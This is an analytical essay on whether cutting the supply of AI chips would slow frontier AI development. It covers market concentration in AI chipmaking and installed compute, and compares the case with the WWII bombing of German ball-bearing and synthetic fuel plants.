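# Would disrupting semiconductor chokepoints slow frontier AI development?

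## How chip supply limits AI development, and what a chokepoint is

Frontier AI models, the most capable at any given time, require very large amounts of computing power, or compute, to train, study and run. Most of it comes from specialized AI chips. A few companies make these chips and the machines and parts needed to produce them, and many of the most important factories are in Taiwan, which China claims. A war, blockade, embargo or shortage could therefore cut the supply. How much would that slow AI development, and for how long?

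One common view is that disrupting chip supply would more or less stop AI development. In *The Geopolitics of AI Chips will Define the Future of AI*, the venture investor Toews (2023) called Taiwan a "single point of failure" for the whole field and expected a conflict there to paralyze it. Toews conceded that chips already in use would keep working. The Second World War gives some reason for doubt. Allied planners thought German industry could not do without a few ball-bearing factories, yet German arms output kept rising after bombers hit them. The later bombing of synthetic fuel plants did far more harm. Economies have often, but not always, managed without an industry that everyone had called vital, so a small number of suppliers does not by itself show whether a disruption would stop AI development.

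### From design to data center

An AI accelerator is a processor for the arithmetic of neural networks, with fast memory mounted beside it. Nvidia designs graphics processors (GPUs), the most common kind of accelerator, and holds about 90 percent of the market for those used in data centers, according to Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*. That figure leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. The research group Epoch AI found that Google held more AI compute than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon at the end of 2025, thanks to its own designs.

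Nvidia owns no chip factories. It sends its designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' chips. The foundry prints circuit patterns onto silicon wafers in layers, and the finest layers require EUV lithography, which prints with extreme ultraviolet light. ASML, a Dutch company, makes every EUV machine. Foundries use each machine for years, so a halt at ASML would mostly prevent new factories from opening. Existing factories could keep running while spare parts and servicing remained available.

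The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) does most of the fabrication. It took 72.5 percent of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9 percent for Samsung and 5.4 percent for China's SMIC, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). This understates TSMC's dominance in AI chips, because the total includes simple chips for televisions and power supplies. Egan's 2025 figure for TSMC's share of the most advanced chips is about 90 percent.

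The processor needs data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it, so it uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips mounted beside the processor. Three companies sell nearly all HBM. SK Hynix had 50 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64 percent and Samsung 15 percent. Samsung may since have taken the lead. The investment firm Bernstein estimated third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix, as reported by 권 (2026) in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. Bernstein worked from Korean export statistics, so these figures are rough. Both companies are South Korean, and together they took 83 percent of second-quarter revenue, which matters more for a disruption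 than which of them leads.

Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory into one accelerator. TSMC dominates this step too, with its CoWoS method. The older version sets the processor and memory side by side on a sheet of silicon that wires them together. Accelerators have grown so large that this sheet has run into physical limits, so the newer CoWoS-L connects the pieces with small silicon bridges. TrendForce expects CoWoS-L to remain the main packaging for AI chips through 2028, according to 蘇 (2026), in *台積CoWoS-L產能吃緊 Intel EMIB-T能否搶走AI封裝訂單？*. One buyer, Nvidia, has booked over half of TSMC's CoWoS capacity for 2026 and 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27*.

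Finished accelerators go into servers, which go into data centers. Ownership is much less concentrated at this last step. Google, the largest owner, had roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

### Installed stock and deliveries

When a factory stops making chips, the chips already in data centers keep running. The installed stock is all the AI chips working in data centers at a given time, and deliveries are the new chips added to it in a given period. A cut in production reduces deliveries, but it affects the installed stock only slowly, as fewer new chips are added and existing chips wear out after several years.

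The computing capacity of AI chips is usually measured in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip that many developers used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines the unit by peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. That total had tripled during the year, so roughly 13 million of the 20 million were less than a year old. Epoch AI estimated that 12 to 16 million of the 20 million were running, assuming installation takes one or two quarters.

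If deliveries had stopped completely at that moment, data centers would still have had 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents to install, enough to raise running compute by 25 to 67 percent. Growth would then have ended. Had total sales instead tripled again in 2026, which is about what Epoch AI expected, they would have reached 60 million. A year-long halt would therefore have left the world with a third of the compute it could otherwise have had, but with more running compute than when the halt began. How much this would have slowed AI progress depends on whether progress needs compute to keep growing or only needs a large amount of it.

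How much chip supply limits AI development also depends on how developers divide their compute between training new models, running experiments on methods and designs, and serving customers. Serving has required more compute since the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A developer with a fixed stock of chips can protect training by serving fewer customers, but revenue from customers pays for the chips. It can also protect training by cutting experiments, but researchers use experiments to find algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that reach the same capability with less compute. Egan argues that more compute allows more and better experiments. A lab that cut experiments to finish one big training run could therefore end up with a weaker next model.

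### Three tests of a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that few suppliers can perform, that buyers cannot easily do without, and that takes a long time to rebuild.

The number of suppliers is the easiest to check, but on its own it is weak evidence of a chokepoint. Current market shares give little information about who could be selling in a year if the leader disappeared and prices rose tenfold.

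The second test is the lack of a ready substitute, which is usually a matter of degree. Intel and Samsung both brought chips of the newest "2nm" generation to market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). In principle, this gives TSMC's customers two alternatives. But those chips were a laptop processor and a phone processor, and an AI chip designer who switches must rework the design for the other company's process and then get enough working chips out of each wafer. When Samsung began 3nm production in 2022, between 10 and 20 percent of its output worked, against perhaps 80 percent at TSMC, by the estimates that Toews cited. He thought Samsung would need years to match TSMC's output of AI chips even in the best case. Samsung has presumably improved its yields since then, but a designer who switches must still requalify the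 product. Even an established supplier can have trouble getting a product approved. SK Hynix had problems with data signals in its latest memory, HBM4, which delayed customers' approval and pushed volume production into the third quarter of 2026, according to the TrendForce analysis that 권 reported.

The steps in chip production differ most in how long they take to rebuild. Lead times for packaging equipment are at least seven to nine months, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*. The 200,000 wafers in the title is a monthly figure based on market talk, but it suggests that packaging capacity can grow quickly when someone pays for it. A leading-edge fabrication plant takes years to build, and money alone is not enough. GlobalFoundries had the backing of an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund and spent billions of dollars trying to keep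 up with TSMC, but gave up on leading-edge manufacturing in 2018.

By these tests, EUV lithography and advanced fabrication are clear chokepoints. HBM is probably one too, mostly because so much of it comes from a single country. Packaging is more doubtful. TSMC has a large lead, but packaging looks faster to rebuild than the other steps, provided that toolmakers can still deliver. Chip design is the weakest candidate, since several companies already design accelerators that compete with Nvidia's.

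### Four responses that blunt a disruption

Firms and governments do not sit still when supply stops. The first thing they can draw on is a stockpile, goods or materials in reserve that keep production going for a while. The simplest measure of this buffer is the stock divided by essential monthly use:

months of cover = stock ÷ essential monthly use

The word "essential" does most of the work. Take a factory that holds 600 cylinders of a special gas and normally uses 100 a month. It appears to have six months of cover. If 40 of the 100 go to products that it can drop, essential use is 60 and the cover is ten months. If engineers then find a way to recycle a third of the remaining gas, use falls to 40 and the cover rises to 15 months. And if a second supplier can still send 20 cylinders a month, the factory draws only 20 from its reserve, which now lasts 30 months. Should the lost supplier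 need two years to recover, the factory would run dry on the first three calculations and get through on the last, with the same 600 cylinders throughout. (The formula suits materials that production uses up. It makes no sense for installed AI chips, which do the same work next month as this month.)

Recycling and the second supplier are both forms of substitution, which means getting around a scarce input by switching to another input, supplier, design or method. For example, 蘇 reported that TrendForce expects Intel's EMIB-T packaging technology to attract orders that TSMC lacks the capacity to fill.

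Dispersal means spreading production over more sites so that the loss of one matters less. In July 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, described CoWoS packaging capacity as extremely tight, while outside packaging companies were expanding (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). DIGITIMES lists ASE, Amkor and UMC among the firms adding such capacity. But ASE and UMC are Taiwanese companies, and any sites they add in Taiwan would protect against a fire in one building but not against a blockade of the island.

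The last response is reallocation, moving a scarce input from less important uses to the most important one. How much this can achieve varies widely between production steps. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, by Epoch AI's estimate. The rest of the dies went into phones, laptops and other products. If half of advanced fabrication capacity were lost, manufacturers could in principle shift wafers from phones to AI chips and make as many AI chips as before. If half of CoWoS capacity were lost, there would be almost no other users to take it from. Fabrication capacity may be harder to reallocate now, because TSMC's 3nm and 2nm lines were also in short supply by the third quarter of 2026,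 with Apple and Nvidia as the dominant customers, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026).

Finished compute can also move between users. OpenAI used roughly 10 to 15 percent of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-supplied frontier developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest ran recommendation systems, smaller models and cloud customers' work. A rich lab facing a chip shortage could try to rent some of it. Such deals already happen. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to take over xAI's entire Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Toews expected a cutoff to raise rental prices sharply, which would help the giants and hurt startups. But the share of compute held by other users is shrinking. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two leading labs that start with 20 percent of the world's compute and grow a third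 faster than the total would hold about 80 percent within five years. If a cutoff came late in that period, little compute would be left for them to rent from others.

### Output, progress and the race between countries

Three questions often run together in arguments about chokepoints. Does chip output fall? Does AI progress slow? Does one country fall behind another?

A disruption can reduce chip output, slow frontier AI progress, or change which country leads, and it can have any one of these effects without the others. An earthquake that shut some of TSMC's lines for a month would reduce output, but frontier labs might hardly notice if phone makers bore the loss. American export controls, which bar sales of advanced AI chips to China, are meant to change who has the compute. They need not reduce output, because Nvidia can sell the same chips elsewhere. A war that closed TSMC's factories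 would cut output drastically and might well slow progress everywhere, but its effect on the race is much less clear. Egan regards compute as the most meaningful advantage the United States has over China in AI, and American companies depend on TSMC for most of their advanced chips. Losing TSMC could therefore slow the whole field and still bring China closer to the lead.

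## The bombing of German ball-bearing factories, 1943–44

Aircraft engines, tanks, trucks and machine tools depend on ball bearings, rings of hard steel balls that let a shaft turn with little friction. In 1943 about half of Germany's bearings came from factories around one Bavarian town, Schweinfurt. American bombers badly damaged those factories twice in two months, but German arms production continued. *Economic Warfare in Twentieth-Century History and Strategy* (Harrison, 2020) treats Schweinfurt as the standard example of an attack on a supposedly vital industry that did not cause the expected crisis.

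### Why American planners chose bearings

In December 1942 General Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces, ordered a study of how far bombing could wear down the German war effort before an invasion. The Committee of Operations Analysts carried out the study. According to the official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, its members included a historian from Princeton and a banker from J. P. Morgan but no specialist in industrial engineering. The committee's report of March 1943 ranked bearings second among its targets, after fighter aircraft and ahead of oil.

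The committee sensibly asked about Germany's minimum needs as well as its output, and how long a loss would take to affect the front. American analysts had already seen how easily people inside an industry confuse needs with output. US railway experts had told them that any cut in the country's railway capacity would have serious effects, but further study suggested that the war effort could absorb the loss of almost a third of it.

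The committee was less careful with bearings. It believed that firms had not stockpiled them and could not practically do so, that only the larger plants could make the full range, and that shortages would begin within a month and eventually affect all high-speed equipment. It also relied heavily on American factories as a guide to German ones. According to the bombing plan that followed, destroying the chosen plants would remove an estimated 76 percent of bearing production. British economic-warfare officials agreed with the choice. But Arthur Harris, who ran the Royal Air Force's bombers, dismissed bearings as one of the "panacea targets", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Cost of Schweinfurt* (2010). The official history finds that the committee somewhat overestimated how vulnerable the plants were and underestimated how far users could economize.

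### The raids and bearing output

On 17 August 1943 the Eighth Air Force, the American bomber force in England, sent 376 bombers against Schweinfurt and a fighter factory at Regensburg, and lost 60. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report* (1945), based on a large official inquiry into German factories and files at the end of the war, puts the losses at 36 for the Schweinfurt group and 24 for the Regensburg group. The official history reverses these two figures. On 14 October, 291 bombers set out for Schweinfurt and 60 did not return.

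The Eighth Air Force could not keep losing a fifth of its bombers in a day, so it stopped flying deep into Germany without fighter escort and left Schweinfurt alone for four months. It went back in February 1944, when long-range fighters could protect the bombers, and the RAF attacked the town only after that. A new Allied directive that month still ranked bearings among the top targets, alongside aircraft plants, according to *Execution and Evaluation*, a memoir chapter by one of the campaign's planners.

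The most detailed monthly figures cover the ball department at Kugelfischer, one of the main Schweinfurt works. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, its output fell from 140 tons in July to 69 in August and 50 in September, and did not visibly recover until November. September's output was 36 percent of July's, almost the same as the Bombing Survey's figure for Schweinfurt as a whole, 35 percent of the level before the raid. Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs of a drop of only 38 percent. He may have meant the whole country. If so, the figures roughly agree, because Schweinfurt made half of Germany's bearings and a 65 percent fall there would remove about a third of the national total.

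The October raid did more damage. Speer thought it destroyed 67 percent of Schweinfurt's capacity. The Otago Daily Times' *Works Inactive* (1943) reported the American commander, Brigadier General Anderson, as saying that the entire works were inactive and that the Germans might eventually restore them to 25 percent. He was much too optimistic. Production was back at its old level by the autumn of 1944, despite further attacks. But the recovery took a year, and arms makers must have had far fewer bearings than before for much of that time.

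### How arms makers coped

Stocks of bearings helped at first. Speer said they could cover six to eight weeks. If the national supply fell by a third and use stayed the same, stocks of that size would have filled the gap for 18 to 24 weeks after the August raid, until some time between late December and early February. In practice they ran low sooner, presumably because a spare bearing of the wrong size is useless. Factories sent men with knapsacks to collect whatever Schweinfurt had made that day. *Execution and Evaluation* describes supplies as close to exhaustion after two months, just as production began to recover.

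Most of the machines survived. Kugelfischer had 663 machines destroyed or damaged in August, but the Bombing Survey found that at Schweinfurt, and in most similar raids, machine tools suffered far less than the buildings around them. Replacements were also easy to find, because German manufacturers treated machine tools as long-term investments and had built up a comfortable reserve. German industry as a whole never came close to running short of them.

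Germany also looked for finished bearings in Sweden and Switzerland. The official history credits redesign and these purchases with sparing Germany the worst effects of the bombing, but it gives no tonnage for the purchases. The imports may have mattered most for sizes that Schweinfurt could no longer supply.

Redesign probably did more than stocks to cover the shortfall. German engineers replaced scarce bearings with types in better supply, including plain bearings, which are sleeves in which a shaft turns without balls. Before the raids, manufacturers had used ball bearings in many places where plain ones would do. The national shortfall was about a third, so cutting use by a third would have closed it without drawing on stocks.

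The government also appointed a commissioner with unlimited priority for workers and materials, who began spreading the industry over more sites. This can't have helped much in the autumn of 1943, because Speer could not move the plants immediately without stopping production when bearings were scarcest. Dispersal mattered later, when the bombers returned in February 1944 to a much less concentrated industry.

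### What dispersal gained and cost aircraft makers

German aircraft production shows the benefits and drawbacks of dispersal more clearly. American bombers began attacking airframe factories in the summer of 1943. The German air force accepted 725 Me 109 fighters in July, 536 in September and 357 in December, according to the Bombing Survey. Bombs caused only part of this fall. Breaking up and moving factories also reduced output, and bad weather delayed the flights each plane had to make before acceptance. Harrison reports German estimates that dispersal alone prevented factories from building up to half of the Messerschmitts they could otherwise have produced between mid-1943 and early 1944. The official history estimates that German industries lost as much production by reorganizing in response to the bombing of 1943 as they had lost to the early bombs themselves.

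From the last week of February 1944, the Allies hit every known aircraft plant in Germany. According to Engineering and Science Monthly, the leaders of the German aircraft program estimated that the raids had destroyed three-quarters of the capacity at three-quarters of the fighter plants and would halve scheduled output for about two and a half months. Instead, production of single-engine fighters rose by 30 percent in March, and by September it had tripled. In 1944 the air force reportedly accepted 39,807 aircraft, compared with 15,596 in 1942.

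Dispersal was only partly responsible for this. Airframe factories had a lot of spare capacity, and a new staff under Speer's ministry added shifts, cut the number of aircraft types and drew heavily on stocks of parts. It may also have sacrificed quality and spare parts to raise output. Dispersal also had drawbacks, because scattered plants needed larger stocks and depended more on railways, which the Allies later bombed heavily.

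The extra fighters did Germany surprisingly little good. German generals told the Bombing Survey that they had only 80 operational planes to oppose the Normandy landings in June 1944. The Survey never established what happened to most of the new aircraft, though a lack of fuel and pilots probably grounded many. Weapons output was a poor measure of fighting strength once other inputs ran short.

### The Survey's verdict and Speer's four months

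The Bombing Survey's directors, who included the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, found "no evidence" that the attacks on bearings had "any measurable effect on essential war production." They based this on the files of bearing makers and their customers and on interviews with officials. Speer likewise said that Germany did not lose a single tank, plane or other weapon for lack of bearings. That is probably a slight overstatement, since another German witness, quoted in EUCMH's *The Effects of Allied Bombing of Germany* (2022), said that shortages of fuel, bearings and some metal parts had delayed the new jet aircraft.

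The raids may have slowed the growth of German arms output even though no effect has been measured. Harrison points out that nobody has built the model of the German war economy needed to tell. An index of German arms output, set at 100 for early 1942, climbed to a little over 230 by mid-1943 and then stopped rising until early 1944. The Schweinfurt raids fell within this pause. They are unlikely to have started it, because output had levelled off by about the time of the first raid, and the historian Adam Tooze attributes the pause to an earlier British campaign against the Ruhr. But a shortage of bearings could have prolonged it somewhat.

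Speer disagreed with the Survey about what continuous attacks on the bearing industry would have done. Asked after the war, he said they would have critically weakened arms production after two months and stopped it completely after four, according to *Execution and Evaluation*. He believed the Allies had given up a success that was within their reach.

The two-month part of this is plausible on Speer's own figures. If bombers had knocked out all the plants on the American list at once and kept them out, supply would have fallen by 76 percent. Stocks for six to eight weeks would have filled the gap for eight to ten and a half weeks. After that, arms makers would have had only the remaining quarter of production plus imports. Arms production would have stopped completely two months later only if this supply could not sustain even the most important weapons. That seems unlikely, given how many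 bearings went to uses that did not need them.

The Allies could not have sustained repeated raids in 1943. At a loss rate of 20 percent per raid, a force of 300 bombers without replacements would shrink to about 120 after four raids. By the time escorts made repeated attacks sustainable, the industry had dispersed. Allied bombers attacked Schweinfurt 22 times during the war, according to WW2DB's *Schweinfurt Ball Bearing Factories*, and bearing production still recovered during 1944. But most of the repeated attacks came after the industry had dispersed, and the Allies never tried them against the concentrated industry of August 1943. Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that the Survey acknowledged that prompt follow-up attacks might have changed the result. The synthetic fuel campaign of 1944, in which bombers returned as soon as plants restarted, did far more damage.

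Speer ran the ministry that restored the factories, so he knew the situation better than almost anyone, but he also had a reason to exaggerate the danger, since a narrower escape made his own work look more impressive. Harrison questions both the factual basis and the motives of a similar claim by Speer, that German arms output in 1944 would have been 30 to 40 percent higher without bombing. Speer also did not always give bearings the same emphasis. According to EUCMH's *Heavy Strategic Bombing Against Germany* (2022), when interrogators asked him in 1945 whether bombing alone could have forced a surrender, he answered that attacks on the chemical industry would have sufficed, and named bearings and power stations only as further targets of the same kind. Speer was probably right that a sustained attack on a concentrated bearing industry would have done serious harm, but his four-month deadline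 is much harder to believe.

### Olson's argument about substitution

The economist Mancur Olson explained the general pattern in *The Economics of Target Selection for the Combined Bomber Offensive* (1962). Target planners, he argued, treated production as if it followed a fixed recipe. In the simplest version of that assumption:

weapons built = bearings available to arms makers ÷ bearings per weapon

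If every user loses the same share, a third fewer bearings means a third fewer weapons. Olson objected that an economy under attack can change both numbers on the right-hand side. A VoxEU column on his work describes this process as sliding along the production frontier, where the economy gives up less important things to keep making the most important ones.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a country makes 300 bearings a month, using 200 to build 20 weapons and 100 for everything else. If it loses 100 bearings, it can still build all 20 weapons by diverting the other users' supply. If engineers also cut the bearings needed per weapon from ten to eight, the 20 weapons need only 160, so the country could lose 140 bearings before weapons output fell. But substitution has limits. If the country lost 76 percent of its supply, as the American planners intended, it would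 have 72 bearings left, enough for nine weapons, less than half its original output.

Olson drew a broader lesson from this: whether something is a necessity depends more on how people use it than on what it is. The Bombing Survey thought the American planners were right that German war production could not do without an adequate supply of bearings. But the planners wrongly assumed that Germany needed all the bearings it was using.

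There is some statistical evidence that Germany protected arms production at the expense of other goods, although it comes from the bombing of whole towns. British investigators compared 21 heavily bombed German towns with 14 that had largely escaped bombing, from April 1943 to June 1944. Total output in the bombed towns fell 13.7 percent short of the comparison group, while war production fell only 6 percent short, and the gap in war production narrowed over time. Harrison reports that the investigators attributed this narrowing to Germany's growing skill at shifting the damage onto civilian industry.

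Olson thought that attacks on supply could sometimes work. He expected substitution to work mainly in rich economies, where any good has many inessential uses, and when the loss was partial. He gave German synthetic fuel as a case where substitution failed. Harrison and Voth, in *War of attrition*, find that the German civilian economy could absorb losses only until civilians had no more sacrifices to make, after which war production began to decline.

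### How far chips resemble bearings

The argument that losing Taiwan would paralyze AI resembles the American planners' argument about Schweinfurt. Both infer that because a vital component comes mostly from one place, losing that place must stop everything that uses it. The experience of 1943 is a good reason to distrust that inference. As with bearings, much of the chip supply goes to less important uses, such as phones and laptops, which manufacturers could give up first.

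AI developers would have less waste to cut in a shortage than German aircraft makers did. A bearing costs very little compared with the aircraft around it, so designers had no strong reason to use fewer until supply fell. AI accelerators are expensive enough that buyers already try hard to get the most out of each one. Labs could still free up some chips, mostly by changing what they run on them, for instance by serving fewer customers. There is also no good equivalent of the plain bearing. An older chip can do the same arithmetic, but it takes longer, uses more electricity, and still has to be manufactured.

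The two industries differ much more in complexity. Bearing makers could repair a lathe or take one from another factory, and Germany had plenty because much of its industry worked only one shift a day. Advanced chip factories have very little idle capacity, and only ASML could supply new EUV machines. It's also hard to imagine splitting a leading-edge fab into dozens of small workshops, as the Germans did with aircraft factories. A replacement fab takes years to build, whereas Schweinfurt's output began to recover within three months of the first raid.

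A loss of chip production would probably be much harder to repair than a loss of bearing production, but slower to do harm. In early 1943 Germany had only about three single-engine fighters in service for each one it built per month, so it had to replace that force with new aircraft every three months. Any break in production would quickly have weakened it. AI chips already in data centers would keep working for years.

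It also matters whether the disruption is continuous. The Germans had time to make repairs at Schweinfurt because the bombers stayed away for two months after the first raid and four months after the second. An earthquake or a fire at a chip factory would give its owners a similar chance to make repairs. A blockade of Taiwan would be closer to the continuous attack that Speer described, because even undamaged factories could not resume deliveries while it lasted.

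## The bombing of German synthetic fuel plants, 1944–45

The bombing of German synthetic fuel plants is the main wartime case in which attacking a single industry worked. Germany had little oil of its own and made much of its fuel from coal. In May 1944 Allied bombers began a long campaign against the plants, and by September German output of aviation gasoline had fallen by 97 percent. The Eighth Air Force, which had failed at Schweinfurt a few months earlier, carried out much of the campaign. The German air force still received record numbers of new fighters but lacked the fuel to train pilots properly or fly many missions.

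### Fuel from coal

Coal contains much less hydrogen than gasoline, and German chemists made up the difference in two ways. Hydrogenation treats coal or tar with hydrogen at high pressure, which yields gasoline good enough for aircraft. The Fischer-Tropsch process turns coal into gas and then converts the gas into diesel, lubricating oil and some low-quality gasoline. Hydrogenation was by far the more important process. Its plants were due to make 3.78 million tons of fuel in 1944, against about half a million for Fischer-Tropsch, according to *The Combined Bomber Offensive's Destruction of Germany's Refined-Fuels Industry* (Parramore, 2012).

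German aviation fuel depended almost entirely on hydrogenation. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey identified the synthetic plants as the only source of aviation gasoline. *German Oil Production*, a British report, reached much the same view from figures supplied by Dr. Bütefisch of the Leuna works, the largest of the plants. A German fuel official told CIOS, an Allied intelligence body, that only three plants made iso-octane, which was used to make the best grades of aviation fuel.

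These plants were enormous. Leuna stretched for more than two miles, employed about 33,000 people and used over a million tons of coke a year. Even a much smaller hydrogenation plant cost around 100 million Reichsmarks. Each stage of production fed the next through pipes, often at high pressure, so the owners could not split a plant among dozens of workshops as aircraft makers had done.

### The fall in output

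American bombers attacked five synthetic fuel plants on 12 May 1944 and seven on 28 May. The main effort followed the Normandy landings. On 8 June General Spaatz, who commanded the American strategic bombers in Europe, ordered that their primary aim be to deny oil to the German forces. The order stood until the end of the strategic air war, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. By July the bombers had hit every major plant.

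The synthetic plants made an average of 316,000 tons of fuel a month before the raids, 107,000 tons in June 1944 and 17,000 in September. The figures below, in thousands of tons a month, come from the Survey and from Parramore, who draws largely on the Survey's longer reports.

| Month | Aviation gasoline | All oil products |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 1944 | 175 | about 810 |
| May | – | 734 |
| June | 53 | 511 |
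| July | 30 | 438 |
| August | – | 345 |
| September | 5 | 281 |
| October | – | 316 |
| November | – | 337 |
| December | – | 303 |
| January 1945 | 11 | – |

The Air University History Office's *WWII Allied 'Oil Plan' devastates German POL production* reports that production of all petroleum products had fallen by more than 90 percent by September 1944. That figure is right for the synthetic plants, but the total fell by about 65 percent because Germany still had fuel from crude oil and other sources. Production recovered slightly in October and November, when cloud forced American crews to aim by radar and most of their bombs missed.

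### Leuna, raid by raid

*The How and Why Air Attacks Crippled the German Oil-Chemical Industry* (2012), which appears to reproduce a report by the Survey's oil investigators, includes a log of the raids on Leuna. The table lists some of these raids, with output just before each one as a percentage of normal and the estimated recovery time.

| Raid | Output just before | Estimated recovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
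| 12 May 1944 | 96 | – |
| 28 May | 8 | 70% in 22 days |
| 7 July | 76 | 80% in 14 days |
| 20 July | 53 | 70% in 14 days |
| 28–29 July | 35 | 80% in 150 days |
| 24 August | 0 | 70% in 180 days |
| 21 November | 28 | – |
| 14 January 1945 | 15 | 70% in 270 days |

Every raid in the table that hit the plant while it was running stopped production completely. After the first raid, several thousand men got part of the plant working again in about ten days. The bombers came back on 28 May, and the crews restarted production on 3 June and reached three-quarters of capacity by early July. They restarted it two days after the 7 July raid and three days after the 20 July raid. But full recovery took far longer than a restart, and each new raid came before it was complete.

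The raids of 28 and 29 July hit the plant with about nine times the weight of bombs that hit it on 7 July, and the estimated time to regain 80 percent of capacity rose from two weeks to five months. Further raids kept Leuna closed until 14 October. It had recovered to 28 percent by 20 November, but bombing stopped it again the next day. According to the Survey, Leuna ran at about 15 percent from January almost to the end of the war, but the log records a complete stop after 14 January and an estimated 30 days to restart.

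Leuna's production averaged 9 percent of capacity from the first raid to the end of the war. Keeping it that low took 22 raids and 6,552 bomber flights, partly because only about a tenth of the bombs landed inside the plant. The Germans had the labor and materials to repair most of the damage. Even after the last raid, the investigators thought the plant could have returned to 70 percent of normal production in a few months without replacing essential equipment, although the estimate in the log was closer to ten months.

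Other plants went through the same cycle. On 30 August Speer wrote to Hitler that raids had stopped Leuna, Brüx and Pölitz for some weeks, though all three had only recently restarted. The letter appears in *Strategic Bombing Campaign Impact on German Oil Production*.

### Geilenberg's repair program

Speer put Edmund Geilenberg, who had directed munitions production, in charge of repairs. Geilenberg had priority for labor and materials and took skilled workers from tank and locomotive factories. He had 150,000 people repairing oil plants by 1 September and 350,000 by late autumn. According to Parramore, they could restore a plant to full production in six to eight weeks at most, but bombers would put it out of action again within two or three. Leuna's record suggests that this overstates the recovery, since that plant never got above 76 percent after the first raid.

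Geilenberg also started building fuel plants underground, where bombs could not reach them. He began only in the summer of 1944, and his crews soon took parts meant for the underground plants to repair the plants above ground. Building materials were scarce. Harrison and Voth report that Germany moved 4,100 factories in the year to November 1944 and used more than 70 percent of its available construction materials doing so. The underground plants were still unfinished when the war ended.

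General Warlimont, head of the German military's operations staff, had warned in June 1941 that oil would be among the economy's weakest points. If Germany had started putting its fuel plants underground then, it might have saved some production, but the finished plants would still have needed coal and a way to ship the fuel out.

### How long the shortage took to hurt

Germany began 1944 with 440,000 tons of aviation fuel in stock, according to Panzerworld's *Yearly Production and Consumption*. It had used 1,825,000 tons in 1943, or about 152,000 a month, so the stock would have lasted 2.9 months at that rate. Motor gasoline stocks would have lasted about two and a half months and diesel stocks less than two.

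In practice, stocks of oil lasted about six months, because production took until September to reach its lowest point and the armed forces cut their use. The air force cut training first. On 10 July, two months after the first raid, it stopped training bomber crews except to replace losses. By 11 August, the air fleet defending Germany's border with France was flying only fighter defense missions. That month, manufacturers cut the final running-in of aircraft engines from two hours to half an hour.

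Cutting training kept more planes in the air that summer but made the air force weaker later. By the end of the war, pilots were going into combat with 40 to 45 hours of flying time. (An AI lab that gave up experiments to finish a training run would be making a similar trade.)

The army felt the worst effects later still. In December 1944, seven months after the campaign began, Germany launched its last big offensive in the west without enough fuel to complete it. Its planners counted on capturing Allied stocks, and many tank units ran out of gasoline and were lost. In February and March 1945, 1,200 tanks massed against the Soviet army on the Vistula could not move for lack of fuel. Germany had no shortage of new tanks, as production of tanks and other armored vehicles had peaked in December at 1,854.

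The German air force had other problems besides fuel. According to Harrison and Voth, about 30 percent of its fighter pilots were dying each month in 1944, and the Survey judged that it had stopped being an effective opponent by the spring, around the time of the first oil raids. The fuel shortage probably did more to prevent the air force from recovering than to cause its original defeat.

The synthetic fuel plants also made most of Germany's nitrogen, which is used in both fertilizer and explosives. As the raids continued during 1944, monthly nitrogen output fell from about 75,000 tons to 20,000. Farmers had been getting 54 percent of the supply, and the government cut their share, eventually to nothing, to protect ammunition production. This kept up the supply of explosives until about the end of the year, when it fell and manufacturers began filling shells partly with rock salt.

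Synthetic rubber output dropped to a sixth of its wartime peak, but the Survey found no sign that a lack of rubber had limited war production or the army's movements before the war ended. The most likely reason is that tires last for months or years, so a truck that already had them could keep driving without new rubber, while it needed new fuel every day.

### Why this campaign worked

The Allies' persistence in bombing the plants mattered most. After the first raids, Speer told Hitler that Germany's one hope was that the Allied air staff was as scatterbrained as its own. A single round of raids would probably have done little lasting harm. The Leuna plant was back at three-quarters of capacity eight weeks after the first raid, despite a second one in between, and the German air force had nearly three months of fuel in stock.

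The bombers could keep attacking the plants because the Allies controlled the air. By March 1944 American fighters could escort them up to 850 miles from base, according to *Execution and Evaluation*. The oil campaign required a large force, but *Twenty Missions in Hell*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, puts it at only 11 percent of the American air effort in the theater.

Aircraft also had no substitute for aviation gasoline. The army converted some vehicles to run on inferior fuels, but pilots could save fuel only by flying less. By contrast, German engineers had found many machines that could work without ball bearings. If the air force had been able to switch fuels, even constant raids on the hydrogenation plants might have done only moderate harm.

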